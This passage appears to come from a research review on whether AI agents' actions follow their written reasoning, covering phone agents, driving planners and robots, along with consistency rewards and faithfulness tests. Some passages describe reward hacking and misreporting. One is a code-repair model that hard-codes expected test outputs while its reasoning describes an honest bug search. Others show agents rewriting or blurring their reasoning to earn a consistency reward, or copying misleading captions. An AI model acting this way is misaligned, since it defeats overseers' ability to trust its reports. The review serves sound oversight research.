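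Yang and colleagues tested the steps one after another on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each row below adds to the one above. The numbers are percentages of correct steps, except for AndroidWorld, which shows percentages of completed tasks.

| Training | Recorded web tasks | Recorded phone tasks, general goal | Recorded phone tasks, step-by-step instructions | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 3.5 |
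| SFT with traces | 28.5 | 45.7 | 73.1 | 5.2 |
| Examples without traces | 30.2 | 45.5 | 72.6 | 11.3 |
| Extra weight on commands | 32.0 | 44.5 | 75.4 | 13.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 42.7 | 55.8 | 89.5 | 25.2 |

Adding examples without traces roughly doubled success on AndroidWorld, from about 6 tasks to 13. The extra weight added only about two more tasks, but its benefit is clearer in grounding. When the models wrote a trace first, the extra weight raised accuracy from 73.8% to 76.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 81.4% to 83.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Both models still located targets better without a trace until reinforcement learning closed the gap. In a separate test, filtering the data raised accuracy after SFT by 4.5 points on the recorded phone tasks with a general goal.

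The full recipe also works on stronger models. It raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B on AndroidWorld from 30.4% to 42.6%.

#### Useful traces, untested dependence

Yang and colleagues tested whether the trace mattered by removing it when the agent ran. In the agent trained with reinforcement learning, this lowered success on AndroidWorld from 25.2% to 18.3%, and accuracy on recorded phone tasks with a general goal from 55.8% to 52.0%. Accuracy on recorded web tasks barely changed. So writing a trace helped the agent, mostly on live tasks. But the researchers didn't edit the traces, and an agent can benefit from writing its reasoning even if its actions don't follow that reasoning.

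The filters could strengthen or weaken the action's dependence on the trace. Checking that the tap lands on the element named in the trace removes misleading traces, so the text predicts the action better. In the two-cue example, this favours following the trace. Dropping steps that another model can't predict from the input makes the screen a better predictor too, which favours the shortcut. Yang and colleagues tested the filters only together, and measured only task accuracy.

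A more recent training method for coding agents focuses even more on actions. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) fine-tuned the 120-billion-parameter model Nemotron-3.5 to imitate only the recorded actions, and added a penalty that kept its reasoning close to the original model's. The fine-tuned model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 60.7 to 69.1.

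Sandha and colleagues wanted to correct habits such as repeating a command that has already failed. Suppose the original model's reasoning tends to end with a decision to try the command again. If training changes the action but keeps the reasoning the same, the agent could learn to write that it will retry and then do something better. It would score higher but have a larger reasoning gap. They report that the model reasons about as much per step as before, but this doesn't show whether its actions follow from that reasoning.

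#### Can the two approaches be reconciled?

Liu and colleagues effectively multiply the action part of the loss by 0.7, while Yang and colleagues multiply it by 2 to 4. Yang and colleagues also train the agent to act without a reasoning trace, which directly trains the shortcut. Both recipes improved performance on tasks unlike the training data, so better task performance is poor evidence that either one tied actions to reasoning.

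The difference between their agents probably explains why opposite changes both worked. An ALFWorld agent chooses from a list of text commands, so once it has decided to open the fridge, it only has to copy the right line. A phone agent that has decided to tap Confirm still needs training to find the button.

A developer could therefore train the agent differently for choosing a target and for locating it. Yang and colleagues' commands describe the action in words and give its coordinates, so on some examples the developer could mask the words that identify the target and keep the high weight on the coordinates. The agent would get less practice at choosing a target directly from the screen but would still get full practice at locating one that the text has already named. Neither group tested this combination.

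However, extra training at finding targets can lower navigation scores. When Yang and colleagues added 20,000 pure grounding examples to reinforcement learning, their 4-billion-parameter model improved from 54.3% to 61.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding benchmark, but its accuracy on recorded web tasks fell from 49.1% to 43.9%. Across two models and three navigation tests, five of the six scores fell.

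### A robot that ignored its plan

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, measured how much a robot's actions depended on its plan before and after they changed its training. A planner outputs waypoints, each with a target arm position, a gripper setting and a duration. A second network turns each waypoint into movements, and also receives information from the camera images and the instruction. The plan isn't written reasoning, but it raises the same problem, since the second network can determine the movements without it.

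To test this, they replaced every target position in the plan with the arm's current position, which amounts to an instruction to stay still. The robot still succeeded on 91.0% of a set of long simulated tasks, the same rate as with the real plan. The replacement changed its movements only 0.6% as much as rerunning the network with different random noise did.

Xie and colleagues first tried feeding the target position into every layer of the second network. Its movements became extremely sensitive to the plan, but its success rate fell to 15%. During training, the target positions came from the recorded movements, so the distance to the target was almost the sum of the movements the network had to predict. The network learned to split that distance into movements and made little use of the camera input. As with the driver's brake light, the model relied on an effect of the action it was supposed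 to predict.

The final version still fed the target into every layer, but only in the early, coarse stage of generating a movement. The target also remained part of the network's ordinary input throughout. In training, Xie and colleagues added noise to the target and hid it 15% of the time, so the network couldn't rely on it completely. The success rate rose to 96.2%, and replacing the targets now lowered the success rate by 7.4 points.

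The plan therefore had a real but limited effect. When every target was set to keep the robot in place, it still completed 88.8% of the tasks. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might give a somewhat different number. Their failed first attempt is also a warning for tests on written reasoning, because an agent can respond strongly to changes in its trace and still perform its task poorly.

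### Checking the action before the robot moves

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) added a check between plan and movement to a robot model that writes short plans, such as "now I need to pick up the soup". On familiar tasks, the model's plans were all correct, but it still failed about 8% of its attempts. Most failures came from execution, for example when the robot grasped the cream cheese instead of the soup. Wu and colleagues call this mismatch between a written plan and its physical outcome the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap. It is a failure of consistency, and can occur even if the plan influences the movement.

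Their method, SEAL, works as follows at each step of the plan:

1. The model generates ten possible action sequences.
2. A simulator predicts the outcome of each one.
3. GPT-4o looks at images from before and after, and judges whether the outcome fulfils the written plan.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

These are the success rates for the model with the most training data:

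| Tasks | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects in the scene | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned skills | 38% | 53% |

Without SEAL, the per-task results for familiar tasks average 91%, so the gain on those tasks may be closer to six points than eight, but the gains elsewhere are large.

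SEAL can only choose among sequences that the model produces. On the task of putting the cream cheese and the tomato sauce in the basket, it raised success from 30% to 82%. On two tasks involving a carton of milk, success rose only from 2% to 4% and from 0% to 4%, presumably because the model almost never produced a sequence that worked. With the smallest training set, SEAL didn't help with new combinations (18% without it and 16% with it).

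#### The simulator and the judge

The simulator in these experiments was a copy of the test environment, so its predictions were essentially perfect. Once a sequence passed, Wu and colleagues set all the copies to that sequence's final state and continued from there. In effect, the robot had up to ten attempts at each step and kept the first that looked successful. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital replica of its surroundings, and errors in either would reduce the gains.

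The judge has to be reliable as well. Let p be the share of sequences that fulfil the plan, s the share of these that the judge accepts, and f the share of bad sequences that it accepts by mistake. If the sequences are independent, the first one to pass is good with probability

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If the judge accepts 90% of good sequences and 10% of bad ones, and half the sequences are good, the chosen one is good 90% of the time. If only a fifth are good, this falls to 69%. Generating more sequences raises the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that a passing sequence is good. GPT-4o had particular trouble judging whether the gripper was touching an object and what was happening when one object hid another.

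Each GPT-4o query also took 7 to 10 seconds. Wu and colleagues ran the queries in the background and report an average of 347 milliseconds per step with ten sequences and 147 with one.

#### Does the check make the robot faithful?

Wu and colleagues measured task success and didn't edit the plans. Still, the check should make the robot's actions depend somewhat on the plan. If someone changed "soup" to "butter", GPT-4o should reject sequences that pick up the soup, even if the model ignored the new wording when it generated them. That dependence would come from GPT-4o's check, and the model's own choices might still not depend on the plan.

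Foutter and colleagues cite SEAL as an example of aligning actions with text. They consider this alignment necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The plan could still misdescribe the scene or have little to do with why the model behaves as it does.

### When the plan is wrong

SEAL's judge compares the outcome with the current step of the plan, not with the user's request. If the user wants the soup but the plan mentions the cream cheese, the judge will approve a sequence that picks up the cream cheese and reject one that picks up the soup. The check can therefore cause a wrong action when, without it, the model might have departed from its plan and picked up the right object.

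Dong and colleagues' scores for phone agents allow a rough estimate of how often this would matter. If a perfect check made an agent always take the action its trace implies, the agent's execution accuracy would equal its reasoning accuracy. GUI-Owl-7B would gain about 19 points on CAGUI, while AgentCPM-GUI would lose about 6 points on AITZ. The agent would gain in 14 of the 18 pairs of agent and benchmark. These estimates inherit the errors of Dong and colleagues' evaluator, but they suggest that enforcing the trace would help agents that reason well but execute poorly, and hurt agents with strong shortcuts.

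An agent could instead pause when its trace and action disagree, without assuming that the trace is right. In Qu and colleagues' sample of steps by GUI-Owl-7B, pausing whenever the judges saw a mismatch would have stopped about half of the wrong actions and interrupted 7.6% of the correct ones. The agent would have paused on a quarter of all steps, which is a lot for a human supervisor to review.

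This kind of check needs no simulator, because the judges compare the text with the proposed command, but it does need a lot of computation. On Qu and colleagues' hand-picked test steps, GUI-Owl-32B alone was right 88% of the time, nearly as often as all three judges together, but it generated 32 answers for each step.

*Don't Act Blindly* (2026) describes VeriGUI, a phone agent that writes down the change it expects from each action and compares this with the new screen at the next step. This check can catch a tap that had no effect, but it comes too late to stop a purchase or an unwanted message. The agent also writes its expectation after choosing the action, so if it reasons that it should tap Cancel but taps Confirm, it could predict a confirmation page, and the new screen would match.

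## Does reinforcement learning restore the link between reasoning and action?

Reinforcement learning can make an agent's actions match its reasoning more often, but there is little evidence that it makes the actions depend on the reasoning. When only the action was rewarded, agreement between the two fell in one set of experiments and rose in another. Rewarding agreement raised it more reliably, but an agent can earn that reward by changing only its written reasoning.

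### What a reward for the outcome leaves open

If the reward covers only the action, an agent earns the same whether it followed its trace or went directly from the input to the action. GRPO makes a whole attempt more or less likely according to its advantage A. For input x, trace c and action a, the update follows the average of

A · [∇ log p(c | x) + ∇ log p(a | x, c)]

where ∇ is the change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The second term makes a successful action more likely given both the input and the trace, so it can strengthen either route.

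The first term makes the traces from successful attempts more likely, which improves the reasoning if better traces lead to better actions. If the action doesn't depend on the trace at all, good and bad traces have the same advantage on average, and the first term averages to zero. Outcome rewards should therefore improve reasoning most in agents that already act on it.

They also provide no training signal on steps where the agent always makes the same mistake. If all eight attempts in a group tap the same wrong button, they all receive the same reward and every advantage is zero. An agent with a strong shortcut would often produce groups like this. Consistent successes have the same effect. When Hu and colleagues trained a phone agent with GRPO, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero grew from 14% to 48%.

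*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) gives an example from code repair. A model rewarded for passing a few visible tests can hard-code the expected outputs while its reasoning describes an ordinary search for the bug.

### Agreement under outcome rewards

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about images, such as how many objects there were or how they were arranged. They rewarded correct answers and the right format, but not the content of the reasoning. They used another model to check whether each reasoning trace reached the same conclusion as the answer. During training, accuracy rose, but the traces and answers generally agreed less often. The results varied a lot between repeated runs, sometimes more than between different sets of training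 data.

Zhao and colleagues also tested five existing models that other teams had built from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. They began each model's trace with a false statement, for example that a boat was far from some potted plants. The models that best resisted these false statements were also the least consistent, even on ordinary questions. This would make sense if those models had learned to rely on the image and disregard the text. Ignoring an unreliable trace protects accuracy, so a reward for accuracy can encourage it.

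The trade-off isn't inevitable. Commercial models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent than the open models and better at resisting the false starts. However, the researchers could only instruct the commercial models to begin with the false statement, while they could write it directly into the open models' traces.

#### Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning

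Foutter and colleagues used 200 driving samples to compare the driving agent Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator looked at the camera image and both versions' reasoning, and judged whether the explanations differed and whether each fit the scene. The researchers then checked which version planned a path closer to the human driver's.

Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the later version's reasoning was better. But it also improved when neither version's explanation fit the scene, and when the earlier version's reasoning was better. When the two explanations were similar, forward accuracy improved about equally whether or not they fit the scene.

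So the agent often planned better without reasoning better, which suggests that some of the improvement didn't come from the reasoning. This evidence is weak because the researchers divided 200 samples among six categories and didn't edit any traces. A trace can also misdescribe the scene but name the right manoeuvre and influence the path. The result doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards either, since Foutter and colleagues' account of the Alpamayo method suggests that its developers also rewarded good reasoning and agreement between the reasoning and the action.

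#### Why other agents became more consistent

Foutter and colleagues found the opposite in their own planner. When they trained it with GRPO on path accuracy alone, the share of outputs that passed all five of their consistency checks rose from 27.7% to 43.4%.

The improvement came mostly from the two checks that involve the path. The path's agreement with the manoeuvre label rose from 60.1% to 73.6%, and its agreement with the justification rose from 43.2% to 59.1%. The other three checks improved by about four points or less. The average distance from the human's path also fell, from 6.1 metres to 4.2. A more accurate path fits a sensible description better, even if the agent didn't use the description to plan it.

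Zhao and colleagues' questions leave much less room for this kind of improvement, because the model usually only picks an option. They also started from a general model, while Foutter and colleagues started from a planner that failed at least one of the five checks on most of its outputs. These differences could explain why agreement fell in one study and rose in the other.

Hu and colleagues' phone agent falls between the two. GRPO that rewarded only the action barely changed agreement, which went from 71.0% to 71.7%. In Song and colleagues' driving experiments, an agent still swerved after GRPO in response to a false velocity.

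### A consistency reward for a phone agent

Hu and colleagues added agreement to the reward when they trained their phone agent, Faithful-Agent. Each attempt earned

r = 0.85 R₁ + 0.15 R₂

R₁ scores the action. It is 0 if the type of action is wrong. If the type is right, a tap earns less the farther it lands from the reference point, and a key press earns 1 for the right key and 0 for any other. R₂ scores consistency:

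R₂ = (s + 1) / 2

Here s is a score between −1 and 1 computed from keyword rules. The rules search the thought for words about typing, tapping, scrolling, going back or ending the task, and for details such as the text to type or the direction of a swipe. The score is positive if the action agrees with these cues, negative if it contradicts them, and about 0 if the thought is too vague to check.

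These rules mostly compare types of action. Hu and colleagues' examples of the details the rules check don't include the target of a tap, so an agent that wrote that it would tap Cancel but tapped Confirm would apparently count as consistent.

Once an agent reliably takes the right action, consistency can become the main thing it learns from, even with a weight of only 0.15. Suppose all eight attempts correctly press the Back key, but in two of them the agent writes in its thought that it will type something. Six attempts earn 1 and two earn 0.85. Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, the same as if those two attempts had earned 0.

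#### What the reward contributed

The paper's headline result is a rise in success from 13.88% to 80.21% on the altered steps described earlier, where the agent should go back or leave the app. This success rate doesn't measure whether the agent's actions agree with its reasoning. Most of the gain came from training on examples of such steps. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised success to 71.20%, while an agent trained without altered examples reached 16.84%.

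An ablation isolates the effect of the consistency reward. Hu and colleagues also used GuAE, a modified form of GRPO that adds imaginary rewards of 0 and 1 to each group so that the advantages don't vanish. All numbers are percentages.

| Training after SFT | Success on altered steps | Success on ordinary steps | Action consistent with thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.81 | 66.14 | 71.74 |
| GRPO with consistency reward | 78.29 | 64.36 | 82.71 |
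| GuAE | 78.58 | 66.35 | 74.49 |
| GuAE with consistency reward | 80.21 | 65.62 | 80.44 |

The consistency reward raised the score on altered steps by about 1.5 points, or ten or eleven of the 677 in the test, and lowered the score on ordinary steps by 0.7 to 1.8 points.

Consistency rose by 6 to 11 points, but the same rules determined both the reward and the consistency score. The rules may also misclassify many thoughts. They labelled 59% of the original model's steps contradictory, whereas Qu and colleagues' judges found mismatches in about a quarter of GUI-Owl-7B's steps. However, the two results come from different agents and different screens.

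When Hu and colleagues rewarded consistency alone, success on ordinary steps fell to 5.66%. Yet the agent chose the right type of action on 98% of altered steps, where the right type is a system command such as Back or Home. It had probably learned to write that it would go back, and then to go back, on almost every screen, which would keep its actions consistent with its reasoning but fail most ordinary steps.

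### A trained critic for driving

Foutter and colleagues used a more detailed reward. Their critic, Pinocchio, checks five pairs in each output:

- the camera image and the description of the scene
- the description and the justification for the move
- the justification and the manoeuvre label
- the label and the path
- the justification and the path

To build it, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 outputs, some with deliberate contradictions, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the labels. Gemini's labels matched the majority vote of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of a sample, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy on new examples was 87%.

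Leaving aside a term for correct formatting, the reward was

r = −(average path error in metres) + Σ log P(pair is consistent)

The sum runs over the five pairs, and P is Pinocchio's estimated probability. If P falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for one pair, the agent loses about 2.2, as much as it would for an extra 2.2 metres of error.

All the planners below started from the same supervised model and trained on driving in the United States. The results are for about 20,000 scenes in Germany.

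| Training | Path error (metres) | All five pairs consistent | Label and path | Justification and path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Reward for path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Reward for resembling expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

The paper reports gains of 4% and 18%, which are the differences in percentage points between Pinocchio and the two rows above it. The planner trained with Pinocchio also had a path error about 4% higher than the one trained with the accuracy reward. Pinocchio learned from labels produced by Gemini, which also judged the results, so this test somewhat favours the planner trained with Pinocchio. The reward for resembling expert reasoning came from a general model that was not trained on Gemini's labels.

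#### Hazards painted into the scene

Foutter and colleagues also edited 66 camera images to add a hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a fallen cyclist. They used Gemini to judge whether the reasoning and the path each responded appropriately, and whether the two were consistent with each other. The planner trained with Pinocchio passed the combined test in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo. The paper describes this two-scene difference as a 1.6-fold improvement.

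When path and reasoning were scored separately, the Pinocchio planner's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes (31.8%), but its reasoning did so in only 12 (18.2%). In at least nine scenes, the path responded to the hazard and the reasoning didn't. If Gemini judged these correctly, the planner could still react to the image through a process that its reasoning didn't describe, even after training for consistency.

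### Rewriting the reasoning to fit the action

A consistency reward depends on both the trace and the action, so training can raise it by changing either. Suppose a phone agent always taps Confirm on a certain screen because of a shortcut. Its trace ends with "tap Confirm" in 60% of attempts and "tap Cancel" in the other 40%. GRPO with a consistency reward will reinforce the attempts where the trace ends with "tap Confirm". Eventually, every trace ends that way and the agent is perfectly consistent, but the agent would still tap Confirm if someone changed the trace to end with "tap Cancel".

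This outcome is especially likely when the shortcut is strong, because GRPO can only select among the attempts that the agent makes. If every attempt contains the same action and only the reasoning varies, the consistency reward can only select for different reasoning.

Training that removes mismatches by rewriting the reasoning text could be worse for a supervisor than leaving the mismatches in place. Most of GUI-Owl-7B's mismatched steps were mistakes, so a mismatch was a useful warning, and this training would remove it without correcting the mistakes.

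A planner can also earn the reward by being vague. Gemini was told to label a justification as consistent with the path if it made no specific claim about the car's movement, so a planner could score better by writing "proceed with care" instead of "slow to a stop". Foutter and colleagues don't report whether their planner's justifications became vaguer. Hu and colleagues reduce this incentive by giving vague thoughts only half the consistency reward.

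#### Copying a caption

Zhao and colleagues' consistency reward shows that a model's answers can match its reasoning for a bad reason. The reward credited a correct answer only if a judge model found that the reasoning trace supported it. On its own, it worked fairly well, and reasoning and answers stayed aligned during training, but the models tended to rely too much on misleading text.

Training became unstable when the researchers combined this reward with altered examples. They had added a caption or the beginning of a trace to 40% of the training questions, and half of these additions were incorrect. They hoped the model would learn to check the text against the image, but it learned to copy the text. In one test, the caption wrongly said that celery sticks lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates. The model repeated this as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks". A model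 trained on the same altered examples without the consistency reward wrote its own description of the image and correctly answered "carrot sticks".

When a caption was correct, copying it was an easy way to earn the full reward, because it produced a correct answer with matching reasoning. The model's answer may have depended on its trace, but the trace came from the caption, not the image.

### Keeping the reasoning fixed

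A developer can prevent this rewriting by rewarding changes to the action only. *From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots with a method called CoRAct. The robot writes its intended movement and where its gripper should appear in the camera image. Its action generator gradually turns random noise into a movement, so different noise gives different movements.

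CoRAct first trains the whole model on demonstrations, then freezes it. A small additional network learns to choose better starting noise:

1. The network receives the observation and a reference trace, and proposes several noise samples.
2. The frozen generator turns each sample into a movement.
3. One part of the reward compares this movement with the one described in the trace.
4. For the other part, the model predicts the camera image after the movement, and a detector measures how far the gripper is from the point named in the trace.
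5. A method similar to GRPO makes the better noise samples more likely.

The image predictor doesn't receive the trace as input, so it can't just copy the gripper's intended position from the text. The check runs only during training, so the finished robot needs one movement sample per decision, while SEAL generates ten and tests them before acting.

Fixing the trace doesn't fully solve the problem, because the reference traces come from the demonstrations. Simple rules calculate the described movement from the robot's recorded motion, so a movement that matches the text also matches the recording. The noise network also receives the observation and could learn to reproduce the recorded motion without using the text. To prevent this, the same observation would have to appear with different traces that describe different movements.

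Zhang and colleagues report higher task success and closer agreement between reasoning and movement, in simulation and on real robots. They also report that, without further training, the robot could follow a stronger model's reasoning in new situations. This second result is more relevant to faithfulness because it suggests that new text can direct the robot's movements.

### Rewarding dependence directly

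Foutter and colleagues tried two rewards for dependence on the trace. One paid the planner when its trace made its own path more probable than the image alone did:

tanh(10 [log p(a | x, c) − log p(a | x)])

A planner can raise this reward by using its trace better, but also by becoming less certain without one. The other reward compared the path's probability under the planner's own trace with its probability under traces for different manoeuvres.

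The first reward left 25.0% of outputs fully consistent, slightly fewer than before reinforcement learning. With the second, 43.9% were fully consistent, about the same as with the reward for path accuracy. But these figures measure agreement, and Foutter and colleagues don't report how far editing the traces moved the paths. The rewards may have made the paths depend more on the traces without improving agreement.

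Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, did measure dependence. Their agent, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was right about 13% of the time. They compared a reward for correct decisions with

r = (1 if the decision is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 + 0.3d)

where d is 1 if the agent decides differently when its reasoning stops partway through, and 0 if it doesn't.

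#### Any text will do

Interrupting the reasoning disrupts the agent regardless of the reasoning's content, so a changed decision doesn't by itself show that the content mattered. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke at almost every opportunity. Cutting its trace in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, but replacing the trace with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Most of the disruption therefore came from losing the normal form of the reasoning.

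Mendi and Bent estimated the influence of the content by subtraction:

0.403 − 0.277 = 0.126

Keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the decisions than filler did. They then trained three agents with each reward and measured the same difference:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 |
| Correct decisions and dependence | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 |

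None of the six agents exceeded the original model's 0.126. The dependence reward gave steadier results and a higher average than the accuracy reward, but the accuracy-reward runs varied so much that three runs of each can't establish a difference. Mendi and Bent suggest that an agent can earn the dependence bonus by needing some text before it decides, without using the text's content.

The link between reasoning and action was also less damaged in the starting model than in an agent with a strong shortcut. In reconstructed short conversations, a classifier that read the model's internal activations could hardly predict its decision before the reasoning began, but could predict it almost perfectly at the end. The decision seems to have formed during the reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on the decisions alone made the model better at deciding, but it then decided without reasoning, and it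 did worse than the original when it had to reason.

Reinforcement learning failed to improve the agent's decisions, and a lack of variety among its attempts doesn't seem to be the reason. At first, all attempts earned the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups. More varied sampling reduced this to about 3 in 16, but the agent still performed no better.

Jia and colleagues leave the reward unchanged but restrict what the update can reinforce, somewhat like Liu and colleagues' masking under GRPO. Jia and colleagues report that this made models' shortcuts more visible in their reasoning.

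### Tests that would expose rewritten reasoning

Reading more transcripts wouldn't reveal that an agent had rewritten its reasoning to fit its actions. Jia and colleagues set out three requirements for faithful reasoning. *Sufficiency* means the trace C determines the answer A, so H(A | C) is low. *Completeness* means the input X adds little information about the answer once the trace is known, so I(X; A | C) is close to zero. *Necessity* means changing the trace changes the answer.

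An agent that always names its action in its trace meets the first two requirements automatically. If C determines A, then H(A | C) is zero, and

I(X; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | X, C) ≤ H(A | C)

so the completeness measure is zero as well. Only necessity distinguishes this agent from one that acts on its reasoning, and testing it requires an intervention.

The most direct test is to change "confirm" to "cancel" in the reasoning trace and leave the screen unchanged. If reinforcement learning strengthened the link between reasoning and action, the agent should switch to tapping Cancel more often after training than before. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Foutter and colleagues ran this test on their trained agents.

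Exchanging traces between checkpoints would also work, as in Dalton's study of addition. Suppose agreement rises from 70% to 80% during training, and a researcher then gives the trained agent the traces it wrote before training. If the agent has learned to follow its reasoning, its actions should agree with them more than 70% of the time. If it has only learned to write traces that fit its actions, agreement should stay near 70%.

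Both tests need controls for the form of the text, such as a paraphrase or filler of the same length. Removing the trace altogether can be misleading. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3% of the time, yet blocking access to the trace changed Qwen3-8B's answers less than DeepSeek's. Jia and colleagues prefer to measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and the trace, but their measure adds up the sensitivity of every token, so a long prompt can dominate it, as in Liu and colleagues' measurements.

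Developers should also keep at least one test out of the reward. Mendi and Bent did this with their activation classifiers, because an agent trained against a test may learn to pass it without becoming more faithful.
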